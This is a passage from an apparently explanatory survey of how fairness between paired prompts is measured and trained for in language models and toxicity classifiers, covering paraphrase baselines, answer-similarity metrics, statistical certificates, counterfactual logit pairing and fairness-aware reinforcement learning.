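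Only five results were significant after correcting for the number of tests. All five concerned colourful language and the smaller model, and none concerned gender. Those five need some caution because the style edits often rewrote more than half of the text, and the paraphrases could not always change as much. For the gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases were within the tolerance.

The paraphrase baseline was also a stricter standard than repeated sampling. A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a tester might only check whether an edit changes the answers more than repeating the prompt does. The edit did so in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline on any measure. The two tests also use different statistics, so the baseline may not account for the whole difference.

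A test this strict might be unable to detect anything. To check, the team asked the Llama models "Is this patient male?" before and after the gender swap. The answers flipped 87% of the time for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more than after a paraphrase. Still, a study of 100 patients could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points. The 1.4-point gap in the larger DeepSeek model was significant only with 919 questions and without correction for multiple tests.

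Two Qwen3 models still showed clear gender bias when researchers gave them 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds (logit) of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 38%. The researchers estimated this shift with a regression that coded each swap as +1 if it made the person female and −1 if it made the person male. But most of the models' answers were far from 50%, so swapping gender flipped only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. Counting only flips would have shown almost no bias.

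Direction also matters for DiscrimEval, the test of yes-or-no decisions that Wang and colleagues criticised. With the larger Llama model, changing a person from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 73%. None of the 14 changes of race, gender or age exceeded the paraphrase baseline, but those tests compared only the size of the changes. Suppose a paraphrase raises the log-odds by 1 in half the decisions and lowers them by 1 in the other half, while a change of race raises them by 1 in every decision. The changes are equally large, but only the change of race favours a group. Yang and colleagues say their regression doesn't apply as directly to DiscrimEval, because each profile is compared with a single reference person. Reporting the average paraphrase effect, with its sign, beside the average for race would still have been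 useful.

### What the paraphrase baseline leaves open

Individual fairness is concerned with whether an answer changed, while the comparison with paraphrases addresses why. Under a requirement that a man and a woman with the same symptoms receive the same diagnosis, the smaller DeepSeek model failed on about 137 of the 919 questions. The effect on a patient is the same whether the word "she" changed the diagnosis through its meaning or through a quirk of phrasing.

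An input and its paraphrase should also be treated alike. Any sensible metric for diagnosis should put two descriptions of the same patient in slightly different words at distance 0. The 14.1% of paraphrases that flip the model's answer are therefore a second set of violations, and they don't justify the first. A model that flips on any rewording treats like cases differently, even if it doesn't do so only for one group.

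The paraphrase baseline still helps a developer decide what to fix. If a gender swap and a paraphrase change the model's output equally often, training on gender pairs alone may leave most of the problem in place, and the developer might do better to make the model less sensitive to wording in general. If the swap changes the output much more often, the model's handling of gender needs attention. A tester can report both rates.

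Paraphrases can also change the meaning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in a medical description can alter its emphasis or make the patient sound less reliable. Some of the 14.1% may therefore be reasonable responses to such changes, which would raise the baseline and make a real effect of gender harder to detect.

### Judging whether two answers match

A chatbot asked twice for advice on a mortgage will almost never produce the same text, so a measure that requires identical outputs would count nearly every pair as a violation. Someone has to decide which differences between answers matter, and this decision is separate from deciding which differences between inputs matter. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders judged that the answers should not differ for 91% of the paired questions, and found bias in 26% of cases. Most of the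 paired answers had a similar structure but different content.

Human graders are too slow for large tests, so researchers have automated the comparison in several ways. Demir and colleagues, for instance, use AI judges with an open-ended rubric.

CAFFE, the testing framework built by Parziale and colleagues, uses pairs of prompts about stereotypes. It scores how similar in meaning the two answers are, and the pair fails if the score is below a threshold. The tester can choose any threshold, but the researchers recommend 0.9, reasoning that fairness research commonly accepts deviations of up to 0.1 from perfect equality.

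That reasoning treats all scales as if they had the same units. A difference of 0.1 between two groups' loan approval rates has a definite meaning, but the meaning of a similarity of 0.9 depends entirely on the formula used to compute it. The team ran 10,858 pairs of prompts through GPT-4o mini and scored the similarity of each pair of answers with several formulas. With latent semantic analysis, which relies on patterns in which words occur together, 75% of the pairs fell below 0.9. With the cosine similarity of BERT embeddings, the share of the same pairs below 0.9 never exceeded 6.3%.

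Parziale and colleagues chose latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most pairs, but they didn't check those pairs against human judgements, so some of the extra ones may be false alarms. Answers about gay men and straight men must use some different words even if the advice is identical, and a formula that relies on word patterns may score them as less similar. False alarms may also account for some of the reported improvement of up to 60% over an older method. On one task, the older method reported violations by Llama 2 in about 32% of cases and CAFFE in 94%. Without knowing which violations were real, we can't tell whether CAFFE finds more real violations or just raises more false alarms.

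The choice of threshold also changes how many pairs fail. When GPT-4o mini answered questions in the team's main experiment, 71% of the pairs scored below 0.9. The median score was 0.825, so fewer than half would have failed at a threshold of 0.8. A tester could calibrate the threshold by asking the model the same question twice and measuring the similarity of the two answers. If repeated answers to one prompt usually score 0.85, most pairs will fail at a threshold of 0.9, whatever group they mention.

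### Comparing answers claim by claim

FiSCo, a method that Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, has this kind of calibration built in. The tester writes several versions of a prompt for each group, for example with ten men's names and ten women's names, and collects the answers. The method then proceeds in three steps:

1. A language model breaks each answer into separate claims.
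2. For every two answers, it checks whether each claim in one is supported by the other, contradicted by it, or neither. The similarity of the two answers is the share of all their claims that the other answer supports.
3. A statistical test (Welch's t-test) checks whether answers for different groups are less similar than answers for the same group.

If two answers contain five claims each and the other answer supports eight of the ten, their similarity is 0.8. With ten answers per group, there are 100 comparisons between the two groups and 90 within them. A chatbot that gives varied advice to everyone will have low similarity both between and within groups, so its variety alone should not count as bias.

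To test the claim-based similarity score, Xu and colleagues asked professional annotators, for each of 383 sets of three answers, which of two answers was closer in meaning to the third. The score agreed with the annotators 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the best embedding method and 61% for counting shared words. Its advantage over embeddings was small on these answers but larger on artificial ones in which the researchers had altered particular claims (91% against 83%).

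Breaking answers into claims helps a reader see what differs, but the score treats all claims as equally important. If two answers to a medical question contain 20 claims each and disagree only on whether to go to hospital, their similarity is 0.95. By default, a contradiction also lowers the score no more than a claim that the other answer leaves out, although catching contradictions was a particular aim of the method.

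FiSCo flags a prompt as biased if the t-test gives a p-value below 0.05. Among models from 2024 and earlier, it flagged between 5% (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 32% (Llama 3 8B) of prompts for gender. The test would flag about 5% of prompts by chance even if a model treated everyone alike, which matches the lowest figure. The chance rate may be higher, because the t-test assumes that comparisons are independent, but the 190 comparisons come from only 20 answers, each of which appears in 19 comparisons. The number of flagged prompts also depends on how many answers a tester collects, because a large enough sample can make even a tiny difference significant.

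### A model as the rater

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested whether the company's chatbots treat users differently because of their names. They took 1.1 million real requests to ChatGPT and generated answers for users with different names. GPT-4o then compared the answers, judging only whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype.

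The rater's instructions greatly affected its judgments. An early version stated which group had received which answer, and the rater labeled nearly any difference harmful. When the researchers swapped the groups, it often labeled the same difference harmful again, which is a contradiction. They therefore hid which group had received which answer. The rater now has to choose which assignment of the two answers to the groups would form a harmful stereotype, or answer that neither would. It rates each pair in both orders, and the program averages the results.

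A pair of responses can also look stereotyped by chance. When one user asked for projects for "ECE", ChatGPT sometimes suggested education projects and sometimes engineering ones. If men and women each have a 50% chance of getting either kind, a quarter of random pairs will have education projects for the woman and engineering projects for the man, and another quarter will have the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first, which gives 0 here. If women instead got education projects 60% of the time and men 40%, the rates would be 36% and 16%, and the net score would be 20%.

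In this simple case, the net score equals the difference between the two probabilities, 60% and 40%. This difference is also the total variation distance in Dwork and colleagues' definition, which compares probabilities rather than single answers. By that definition, the chatbot with equal probabilities treats men and women alike, even though half of the individual pairs get different answers. A flip rate computed from single answers would count those pairs as violations.

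On random English requests, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for each of six OpenAI models. It was higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2%, while the other models' rates stayed below 1% on every task. For GPT-4o mini, rates were about twice as high when the name came from the chatbot's memory as when it came from a profile the user had written.

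The rater agreed with people more on gender than on race. On small samples of public requests, with 50 pairs of answers for gender, the correlation between its verdicts and average human ratings (where 1 is perfect) was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. The correlation also depended on which model was the rater. For Hispanic and white names, it was 0.69 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.00 with Claude 3 Opus. All of these models are from 2024. Newer ones may do better, but finding out would require repeating the comparison with people.

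### Why the counts can't be compared

| Method | What counts as a violation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAFFE with latent semantic analysis | Similarity below 0.9 | 75% of pairs, GPT-4o mini |
| CAFFE with BERT embeddings | Similarity below 0.9 | At most 6.3% of pairs, GPT-4o mini |
| FiSCo | Answers differ significantly more between men and women than within each group | 14% of prompts, GPT-4o |
| OpenAI's rater | Harmful gender stereotype, minus the reverse rate | Below 0.1% of random chats, GPT-4o mini |

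The table lists two rates for GPT-4o mini, 75% and under 0.1%. Part of the gap comes from the prompts. CAFFE's questions mention a group and a stereotype, and some of them should get different answers, while OpenAI used everyday requests and changed only the user's name. The rest comes from what each method counts. A chatbot that gave women shorter but equally polite answers about car repair might fail CAFFE's threshold and pass OpenAI's test for stereotypes. OpenAI tested separately for differences in quality and found no statistically significant ones.

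The right method depends on what the tester promised. If paired answers may differ in wording but must give the same advice, comparing their claims works best. If the tester promised only that names wouldn't trigger stereotypes, a rater can look for stereotypes directly. A few hundred human judgements on the tester's own pairs would show how often the automatic method is wrong, and in which direction. Embedding similarity takes little enough compute to run on millions of answers, but its threshold is arbitrary without such a check.

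### Bounds over a distribution of prompts

All the results so far come from fixed collections of prompts. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to say something about prompts that nobody has tested. They start from a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as two requests to complete a sentence about a profession, one about a man and one about a woman. A program then draws a random prefix and puts it in front of both. This defines a distribution Δ over an enormous number of possible prompt sets. The quantity they want is

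C = Pr[D(L(P₁), …, L(Pₛ)) = 0],

where P₁ to Pₛ are the prompts in a set drawn from Δ, L gives the model's answer to each, and the bias detector D returns 0 if the answers are unbiased and 1 if they are biased.

Nobody can run every possible prompt, so the method draws 50 sets, counts how many get unbiased answers, and uses Clopper–Pearson, a standard method for proportions, to calculate a range that contains C with at least 95% confidence. If all 50 sets get unbiased answers, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/50), or about 0.93, and the upper limit is 1. A perfect result on 50 draws is thus compatible with bias in up to about 7% of sets. With 500 perfect draws, the lower limit would rise to about 0.993.

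The guarantee covers only the distribution that the prompts came from. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the average range was 0.92 to 1.0 when the prefixes were random strings of tokens, and 0.22 to 0.42 when they were variations on texts known to get around safety training. Both tests used the same 250 underlying sentence pairs. The ranges describe different populations of prompts, so results from random strings give no statistical grounds for a claim about hostile users.

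The results also depend on the underlying prompts. Each certificate applies to one set of prompts with random prefixes, and the published figures are averages over many certificates. With the hostile prefixes, GPT-4's average range was 0.80 to 0.96 on sentences about men and women in various professions and 0.93 to 1.0 on racial stereotypes. The two tests also used different bias detectors, which may explain some of the difference.

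The guarantee also depends on the detector's accuracy. For the sentences about professions, its results matched human perceptions of bias in 76% of cases. The confidence range accounts for sampling error but not for the detector's mistakes, so strictly it bounds the probability that the detector finds no bias. Some models also got high bounds partly because they refused to answer, and a chatbot that refused every prompt would get the best possible certificate.

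*Lumos* (2025), a later framework for certifying language models, can specify the same kind of test. It samples a shared prefix, adds it to each prompt in a set, and has a judge compare the answers. Neither framework requires hostile prefixes. A developer who wants a bound for ordinary users could sample real requests, change the group mentioned in each, and have people check that the pairs deserve equal treatment. The bound would apply to requests like those in the sample, so the developer would have to sample again if the chatbot became popular with, say, patients asking for medical advice.

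## Training a model to treat the pairs alike

A developer who finds that a model treats paired inputs differently can retrain it to treat them alike. The standard methods for classifiers, published between 2018 and 2021, assume that the output is a label or a score, but a chatbot's answer is text. In 2026, Demir and colleagues adapted the approach to chatbots by comparing how highly a second model rates the answers to the two prompts in a pair.

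### Blindness and augmentation

The simplest method is blindness, in which a program replaces every listed identity word with the same placeholder before the classifier sees the text. The placeholder shows that a comment names some group but not which one, so swapping one listed word for another can't change the score. The classifier can still use other hints in the comment, such as "church" or "temple", and it has to give "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" the same score. In the experiments by Garg and colleagues, the placeholder alone scored 0.54 for toxicity, which helps explain why two bland sentences both scored 0.61.

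Augmentation keeps the identity words in each comment and adds variants with other identity words to the training data, under the original's label. If raters marked "Some people are gay" non-toxic, the classifier also trains on "Some people are straight" and "Some people are Muslim", both labelled non-toxic. The copied label is wrong for an asymmetric counterfactual. For example, if "That's so gay" is labelled toxic, its variant "That's so straight" is labelled toxic too.

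Augmentation had only a modest effect. The scores for the gay and straight versions of the bland sentence moved from 0.98 and 0.02 to 0.82 and 0.11. One likely reason is that the training loss is computed separately for each copy. The usual loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. If two non-toxic variants score 0.30 and 0.01, their losses are 0.36 and 0.01, with no added penalty for the difference between the two scores.

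### Counterfactual logit pairing

Counterfactual logit pairing (CLP) penalises that difference directly. Garg and colleagues add a term to the training loss, which becomes

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x')|.

J is the ordinary loss for comment x with label y, g is the logit, E averages over the variants x' in Φ(x), and λ determines how much fairness counts relative to accuracy. To save time, the program draws one random variant per comment instead of computing the whole average.

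For "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight", the ordinary classifier's logits are about 3.89 and −3.89, so the penalty is 7.78. With λ = 5, the penalty adds 38.9 to the loss, about ten times the ordinary loss of 3.91 for classifying the first sentence as toxic. After training with λ = 5, both sentences scored 0.14, which brought the penalty close to 0 and the ordinary loss to 0.15 per sentence. Blindness also makes the penalty 0, but at a score of 0.61 the ordinary loss is 0.94 per sentence. CLP favors the lower score because it still trains on the labels.

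A penalty on logits still responds to small improvements when the classifier is very confident and its scores barely move. But it also penalises differences that affect no decision. For example, a pair with scores of 0.98 and 0.998 has a penalty of 2.3 before multiplying by λ.

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on short non-toxic comments, using the 35 identity words from training. They also measured the gaps between groups in the share of non-toxic comments that the classifier labels non-toxic and the share of toxic comments that it labels toxic.

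| Method | CTF gap | Group gap, non-toxic comments passed | Group gap, toxic comments caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| CLP, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| CLP, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

A small λ halves the CTF gap and slightly improves both group measures. A large λ nearly removes the CTF gap but makes the share of abuse the classifier catches vary more between groups, probably because whether some comments are abusive depends on which group they name. This variation doesn't show up in overall accuracy: the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method.

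When Garg and colleagues applied the CLP penalty only to non-toxic comments, it also equated toxic ones. The classifier's word representations suggest why. The network represents each word as a list of numbers and uses the same list in every comment. The average cosine similarity between identity words rose from 0.25 under ordinary training to 0.81 under this restricted version with λ = 5, which made the words nearly interchangeable. Leaving asymmetric pairs out of the constraint set therefore does not guarantee that the classifier will still distinguish between the two comments in each pair.

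### Searching for the worst-treated neighbour

CLP tests a comment against a random variant, which may not be the one the classifier treats most differently. Two later methods search for the worst case with a fair metric, such as a Mahalanobis distance that gives no weight to identity directions. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, introduced SenSR, which repeats four steps:

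1. Take a batch of labelled comments in the form of embeddings.
2. For each embedding xᵢ, search for the point x with the largest value of loss(x, yᵢ) − c·d²(x, xᵢ), where yᵢ is the comment's label, d is the fair distance and c is a price on moving.
3. Raise c if the average squared distance moved exceeds a budget ε, and lower it if the average is below ε.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss at the points found.

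Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for toxicity and one for the group named, and the distance ignores the second. A classifier computes the logit as 6 × toxicity + 5 × group − 4. A bland remark at (0.2, 0.5) has a logit of −0.3 and a score of 0.43. The point (0.2, 0.9) is at distance zero from the remark but has a score of 0.85. SenSR finds that point and trains the classifier to classify it as non-toxic, which pushes the group weight from 5 towards 0.

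Yurochkin and colleagues tested SenSR on a network that rates words as positive or negative. People's names should all get the same rating, but the ordinary network rated typical white names 7.01 higher on average than typical African American names on its logit scale. When the distance ignored differences along the directions of the 94 names in the test, SenSR reduced the gap to 0.11, and accuracy fell from 95% to 93%.

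SenSR looks for inputs where the loss is high, so it overlooks a variant that the classifier handles better than the original. It also combines accuracy and fairness in one quantity, which makes them hard to weigh against each other. SenSeI, the method of Yurochkin and Sun, separates them by minimising

L(h) + ρR(h).

L is the ordinary loss of classifier h. R is the largest average difference in output that the search can produce by moving inputs an average fair distance of at most ε. R compares the classifier's outputs with each other, so it needs no labels. The developer sets ρ, which plays the same role as λ in CLP.

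R is an average, but a small R also limits how many inputs can have a neighbour with a very different output. If R is at most δ, then for any τ, at most a share δ/τ of inputs can have a neighbour within distance ε whose output differs by τ or more. With δ = 0.01, for example, at most 5% of inputs can have a neighbour within that distance whose output differs by 0.2 or more.

Yurochkin and Sun compared the methods on 400,000 biographies, where the task is to predict one of 28 occupations and the two biographies in each pair differ in their pronouns. Prediction consistency was 94.2% with ordinary training, 97.4% with CLP, 97.6% with SenSR and 97.7% with SenSeI, while balanced accuracy stayed at about 84%. When each biography has only one variant, a random draw always picks it, so searching for one adds little.

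The search can find unfair treatment that no listed pair would reveal. But because it searches over embeddings, the worst point it finds may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The search also depends on a good metric. If the metric puts an insult close to a harmless remark, the classifier will learn to score them alike.

### What each method needs

| Method | Required specification | Can it use rewritten pairs? |
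|---|---|---|
| Blindness | A word list | No |
| Augmentation | Variants that deserve the original's label | Yes |
| CLP | Pairs that deserve equal scores | Yes |
| SenSR | A fair metric and labels | Only to fit the metric |
| SenSeI | A fair metric | Only to fit the metric |

Garg and colleagues produced their variants by swapping words, but neither augmentation nor CLP depends on how a variant was made. Dorner and colleagues chose CLP to train toxicity classifiers on pairs from style transfer and GPT-3. They point out that most other methods for enforcing individual fairness need a metric with a particular mathematical form, which a list of human judgements doesn't supply. A developer with such a list could fit a Mahalanobis distance to it and then run SenSeI, but would lose any judgement that the distance can't express.

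A metric is more useful where nobody knows how to write a counterfactual. Yurochkin and Sun left counterfactual logit pairing (CLP) out of an experiment on census records because it was unclear how to write counterfactuals for them.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning never compares the prompts

Developers commonly improve a chatbot by reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Demir and colleagues used a popular version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and answers with negative results less likely.

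Suppose three answers to a woman's request get rewards of 3, 4 and 5, and three answers to the same request from a man get 7, 8 and 9. Normalizing the rewards within each group turns both sets into −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The 4-point gap between the groups has no effect on training, because training compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

Rewards for different prompts have no common scale, so comparing the two averages wouldn't solve the problem. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person preferred one answer to the other. Its training loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Adding 10 to every reward for the woman's prompt would leave that loss unchanged, so a gap between the two averages may mean nothing.

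Demir and colleagues measured such gaps with the Skywork reward model that they later used for training. They took answers with no gendered or racial words and scored the same answer under both prompts. The reward averaged 0.243 higher when the prompt named a white person instead of a black person, and 0.236 higher when it named a man instead of a woman. The white prompt got the higher reward in 69.0% of comparisons and the male prompt in 73.8%. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a related test, in which researchers put "I am a woman." or "I am a man." before the same response.

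A constant advantage for one prompt does no harm in GRPO, since subtracting the average removes it. But the size of the advantage depended on where the answer came from:

| Answers written for | Average advantage of the white or male prompt |
|---|---|
| White prompts | 0.331 |
| Black prompts | 0.153 |
| Male prompts | 0.379 |
| Female prompts | 0.088 |

The reward model therefore scores an answer slightly higher when it is paired with the kind of prompt that produced it. For gender, the two advantages differ by 0.29. Suppose the reward model gave equal scores to an answer written for a man and one written for a woman when the user is a woman. This difference would then make it favour the answer written for a man about 57% of the time when the user is a man. The preference is weak, but reinforcement learning acts on it at every step, and so rewards the chatbot for tailoring its answers to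 the user's group.

Another remedy is to change the reward model itself. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) trains it under constraints on average differences between groups. Demir and colleagues instead keep the reward model fixed and change what the chatbot learns from it.

### Four objectives for a pair of prompts

Demir and colleagues tested four ways to connect a pair of prompts, x and x'. One of them, Response Matching, compares the probabilities the chatbot gives to the next token of each answer under the two prompts, after the same preceding text. It adds the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions to the training loss, with a weight of 0.1. This treats all differences in wording alike, so it penalizes the chatbot for writing "she" in one answer and "he" in the other.

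The other three objectives compare rewards, which leaves the chatbot free to vary its wording. Reward Symmetrization scores each answer y under both prompts and uses the average:

½[r(x, y) + r(x', τ(y))].

Here r is the reward, and τ is a program that swaps the gendered or racial words, so an answer about a female patient becomes one about a male patient. Averaging the two rewards lowers the score of an answer that does well only for its own group. But an answer with a large gap between its rewards can still outscore one with equal rewards, since 10 and 2 average 6, while 5 and 5 average 5.

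The program τ is an ordinary word-replacement rule with some of the usual faults. It doesn't change names, and it also swaps words that refer to people other than the user, so "his advice to his son" becomes "her advice to her daughter". Demir and colleagues accepted these faults because τ has to run on every sampled answer, and calling a language model each time would be expensive.

Reward Expectation Matching penalises the gap between the average rewards μ and μ' for the two prompts, with the loss ½(μ − μ')². In practice it corrects the reward of each answer. For an answer to x with reward rᵢ, the correction is

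−α(m − m')(rᵢ − m),

where m is the average reward of the other answers to x, m' is the average for x', and α is 0.1. Suppose m is 6 and m' is 4. An answer to x with a reward of 8 loses 0.4, so if its standardised reward was 1, it falls to 0.6. For x' the correction has the opposite sign, and a better-than-average answer gains. The chatbot still improves on both prompts, but more slowly on the one that is ahead.

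This objective relies on the comparison that the reward model doesn't support. If the reward model adds about 0.24 to the score of any answer for a man, identical answers get different scores, and training can close the gap only by making the man's answers slightly worse or the woman's slightly better.

Transformed Reward Expectation Matching removes that problem by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. Its loss is

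½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y'))])² + ½(E[r(x', y')] − E[r(x', τ(y))])².

For the woman's prompt x, it compares the answers written for her with the answers written for the man after τ has changed "he" to "she". It does the reverse for the man's prompt. Any amount the reward model adds to the score of every answer to a prompt applies to both sets and cancels out.

If the chatbot gives both users the same range of answers apart from the swapped words, both gaps are 0. Both gaps can also be 0 when the advice differs, because different advice can earn the same average reward. A chatbot could recommend fixed-rate mortgages to women and variable-rate ones to men, and if the reward model scored both equally, this loss would not detect the difference.

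### The experiment

Demir and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open language model without chat training. They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts, using conversations that never refer to a person. They did this so that every method would start with as little demographic bias as possible.

They then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO, with or without one of the four objectives. Their dataset contained 2,582 pairs, but the main runs used only the 1,737 pairs labelled invariant. About half of those came from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations. They divided the data into four parts, trained on three and tested on the fourth, and rotated the parts so that every pair was tested once.

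For the open-ended test, the chatbot answered each prompt four times, and three AI judges gave each answer 0 to 4 points on four criteria:

- Would the core advice stay the same if the group changed?
- Does the answer assume the same competence and independence?
- Are its warmth, formality and directness the same?
- Does it avoid unrequested comments about the group?

An answer that relied on a stereotype could get at most 1 point on the first criterion. The final score was the median of the judges' averages, rescaled from 0 to 100.

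Each judge saw only one answer and had to imagine how the chatbot would have replied to the other group. This works for a remark about what women usually prefer, which is suspicious by itself, but less well for differences that show up only in a comparison, such as consistently shorter answers for one group.

The team also used forced-choice tests, restricted to black and white people and to men and women. The tests included DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions and 1,819 questions from the difference-awareness benchmark of Wang and colleagues.

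### What training changed

Plain GRPO made the chatbot more helpful but less even-handed. It ended with the largest gap on DiscrimEval, the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment, and lower scores than the starting model on all four criteria. The four objectives reached a similar reward on prompts that mention no group, so they sacrificed little general quality as measured by the reward model.

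Transformed Reward Expectation Matching got the highest scores from the judges. Three sample requests show how its answers differed from those of plain GRPO. Each pair's score is the score of the prompt with the worse answers.

| Request | Plain GRPO | Transformed matching |
|---|---|---|
| Find a Medicare plan for a white or black grandmother | 46.88 | 95.31 |
| Describe the schooling of a typical male or female chef | 60.94 | 92.19 |
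| Write an assignment on political data for a male or female student | 85.94 | 100.00 |

For the black grandmother, the plain version recommended "culturally competent" support and a search for "Black Medicare navigator" programmes. It justified the male student's assignment by his readiness for a technical career, and the female student's partly by the chance it gave her to show creativity. These examples are hand-picked. Demir and colleagues chose the value of α partly because it gave this method its highest judge score, which may slightly favour the method in the comparison.

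Response Matching did well on the forced-choice tests but trailed substantially in open-ended answers. When a user asked about the role of a change-management executive, its chatbot described a general leadership job if the executive was male and a job centred on gender inclusion if the executive was female. The pair scored 26.56, although the divergence between the chatbot's token probabilities under the two prompts was only 0.007.

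Small differences can have this effect because they accumulate over a long answer. If each token has a 1% chance of differing, two 300-token answers have about a 5% chance of staying identical. Once they differ, each answer continues from its own text, but the training penalty compares probabilities only after the same text. In a multiple-choice test, the chatbot picks a single letter, so differences can't accumulate.

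Reward Symmetrization scored 37.50 on the same request. The chatbot trained with it gave both executives similar duties, but added a section on the special value a woman brings. Demir and colleagues suggest that such passages score well under both prompts, so averaging the rewards doesn't discourage them.

BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, did not distinguish between the methods. The model trained with plain GRPO scored better on BBQ than the starting model, although its open-ended answers got worse on every criterion. A developer who relied on BBQ would have concluded that training had reduced bias.

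The objectives slowed the growth of bias, but all of them left the chatbot less even-handed than the starting model. After transformed matching, the reward model still scored the answers written for a group 0.41 to 0.97 points higher on average than the other group's translated answers, which corresponds to choosing the group's own answer 60% to 73% of the time. The starting model is a demanding standard, however, because it was unhelpful, and a chatbot that says little has few opportunities to treat people differently.

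### Keeping the differences that matter

A chatbot trained only on invariant pairs might learn to ignore the group even when it matters, as in a request for notable female filmmakers. Demir and colleagues tested a mixed schedule that added dependent pairs, where the group changes the right answer, and prompts that mention no group. They applied Reward Symmetrization or transformed matching to the invariant pairs and used the ordinary reward for everything else.

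The judges used a separate rubric to score how well the chatbot used the group information in dependent answers. These scores fell under plain GRPO but stayed close to the starting model's under both objectives. Chatbots trained with those objectives used the group information about as much as the one trained with plain GRPO, but with fewer problems of judgement and tone. Answers to agnostic requests, such as gift ideas, also scored better on both rubrics.

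The forced-choice results were less favourable. Training with transformed matching led to fewer correct answers than plain GRPO on questions that require a distinction, and the DiscrimEval gap ended at the same level for all three methods. The chatbot seems to have learned something about when a group matters in requests like those in its training data, but this didn't reliably extend to exam-style questions.

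Consistency training, a related method, trains a model to respond the same way with and without an irrelevant cue, such as a user's guess at the answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares a version that matches the model's outputs with one that matches its internal activations. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested four versions and found that training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones.

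## Whether fairness gains carry over to other pairs

A classifier trained to treat the two texts in a pair alike may have learned to ignore identity in general, or only the particular edits in its training pairs. Testing it on more pairs made by the same program can't show which. Dorner and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on several kinds of pair and tested each one on every kind. Training on pairs made with the 50-word list removed 92% of unequal labels on pairs made with that list, but only 41% on pairs made by style transfer.

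### Training on one kind of pair and testing on another

The classifiers were versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model similar to BERT, fine-tuned to label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. One had ordinary training. The other four also had counterfactual logit pairing (CLP), the penalty on differing logits, with λ = 5. Each of those four trained on 100,000 pairs from a different source:

- word replacement with the list of 50 identity words
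- word replacement with the longer list of about 110 words
- style transfer, in which a network rewrites the parts of a comment that reveal the group
- the full pool, which is 42.5% replacement with the longer list, 42.5% style transfer and 15% GPT-3 rewrites

The test pairs came from the same four sources but from different comments. The table gives balanced accuracy and then pair agreement on each test set, all in percent and averaged over five training runs. The figure in parentheses is the share of the ordinary classifier's disagreements that training removed. If agreement is a₀ before training on pairs and a afterwards, this share is

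(a − a₀) / (100 − a₀).

| Training pairs | Balanced accuracy | 50 words | 110 words | Style transfer | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 78.4 | 81.3 | 76.7 | 78.5 |
| 50 words | 87.0 | 98.3 (92%) | 89.1 (42%) | 86.3 (41%) | 87.3 (41%) |
| 110 words | 87.2 | 93.1 (68%) | 98.2 (90%) | 90.5 (59%) | 92.9 (67%) |
| Style transfer | 85.9 | 95.3 (78%) | 97.1 (84%) | 95.4 (80%) | 95.5 (79%) |
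| Full pool | 85.0 | 95.5 (79%) | 97.8 (88%) | 94.9 (78%) | 95.7 (80%) |

In every column, the classifier trained on that kind of pair did best. The 50-word classifier gave different labels to 1.7% of the pairs made with its own list, but to 13.7% of the style-transfer pairs. A developer who tested it only on pairs made with its own list would overestimate its fairness on style-transfer pairs.

The gains from training on style transfer carried over much better. The classifier trained this way removed 80% of the disagreements on style-transfer pairs, and 78% and 84% on the two kinds of word-replacement pairs. On each kind of word replacement, it also removed more disagreements than the classifier trained with the other word list.

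The table has no column for GPT-3's rewrites alone, but their score can be estimated because the full pool's score is a weighted average. For the style-transfer classifier, 95.5 = 0.425 × 97.1 + 0.425 × 95.4 + 0.15g, where g is the score on GPT-3's rewrites, so g is about 91. The same calculation gives about 76 for the ordinary classifier and 85 for both word-replacement classifiers. These estimates could be off by a few points, but they suggest that style transfer removed nearly two thirds of the disagreements on GPT-3's pairs and word replacement less than two fifths. They also suggest that the longer word list had little or no advantage over the shorter one on rewrites by a method that neither classifier had trained on.

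### Why the transfer is lopsided

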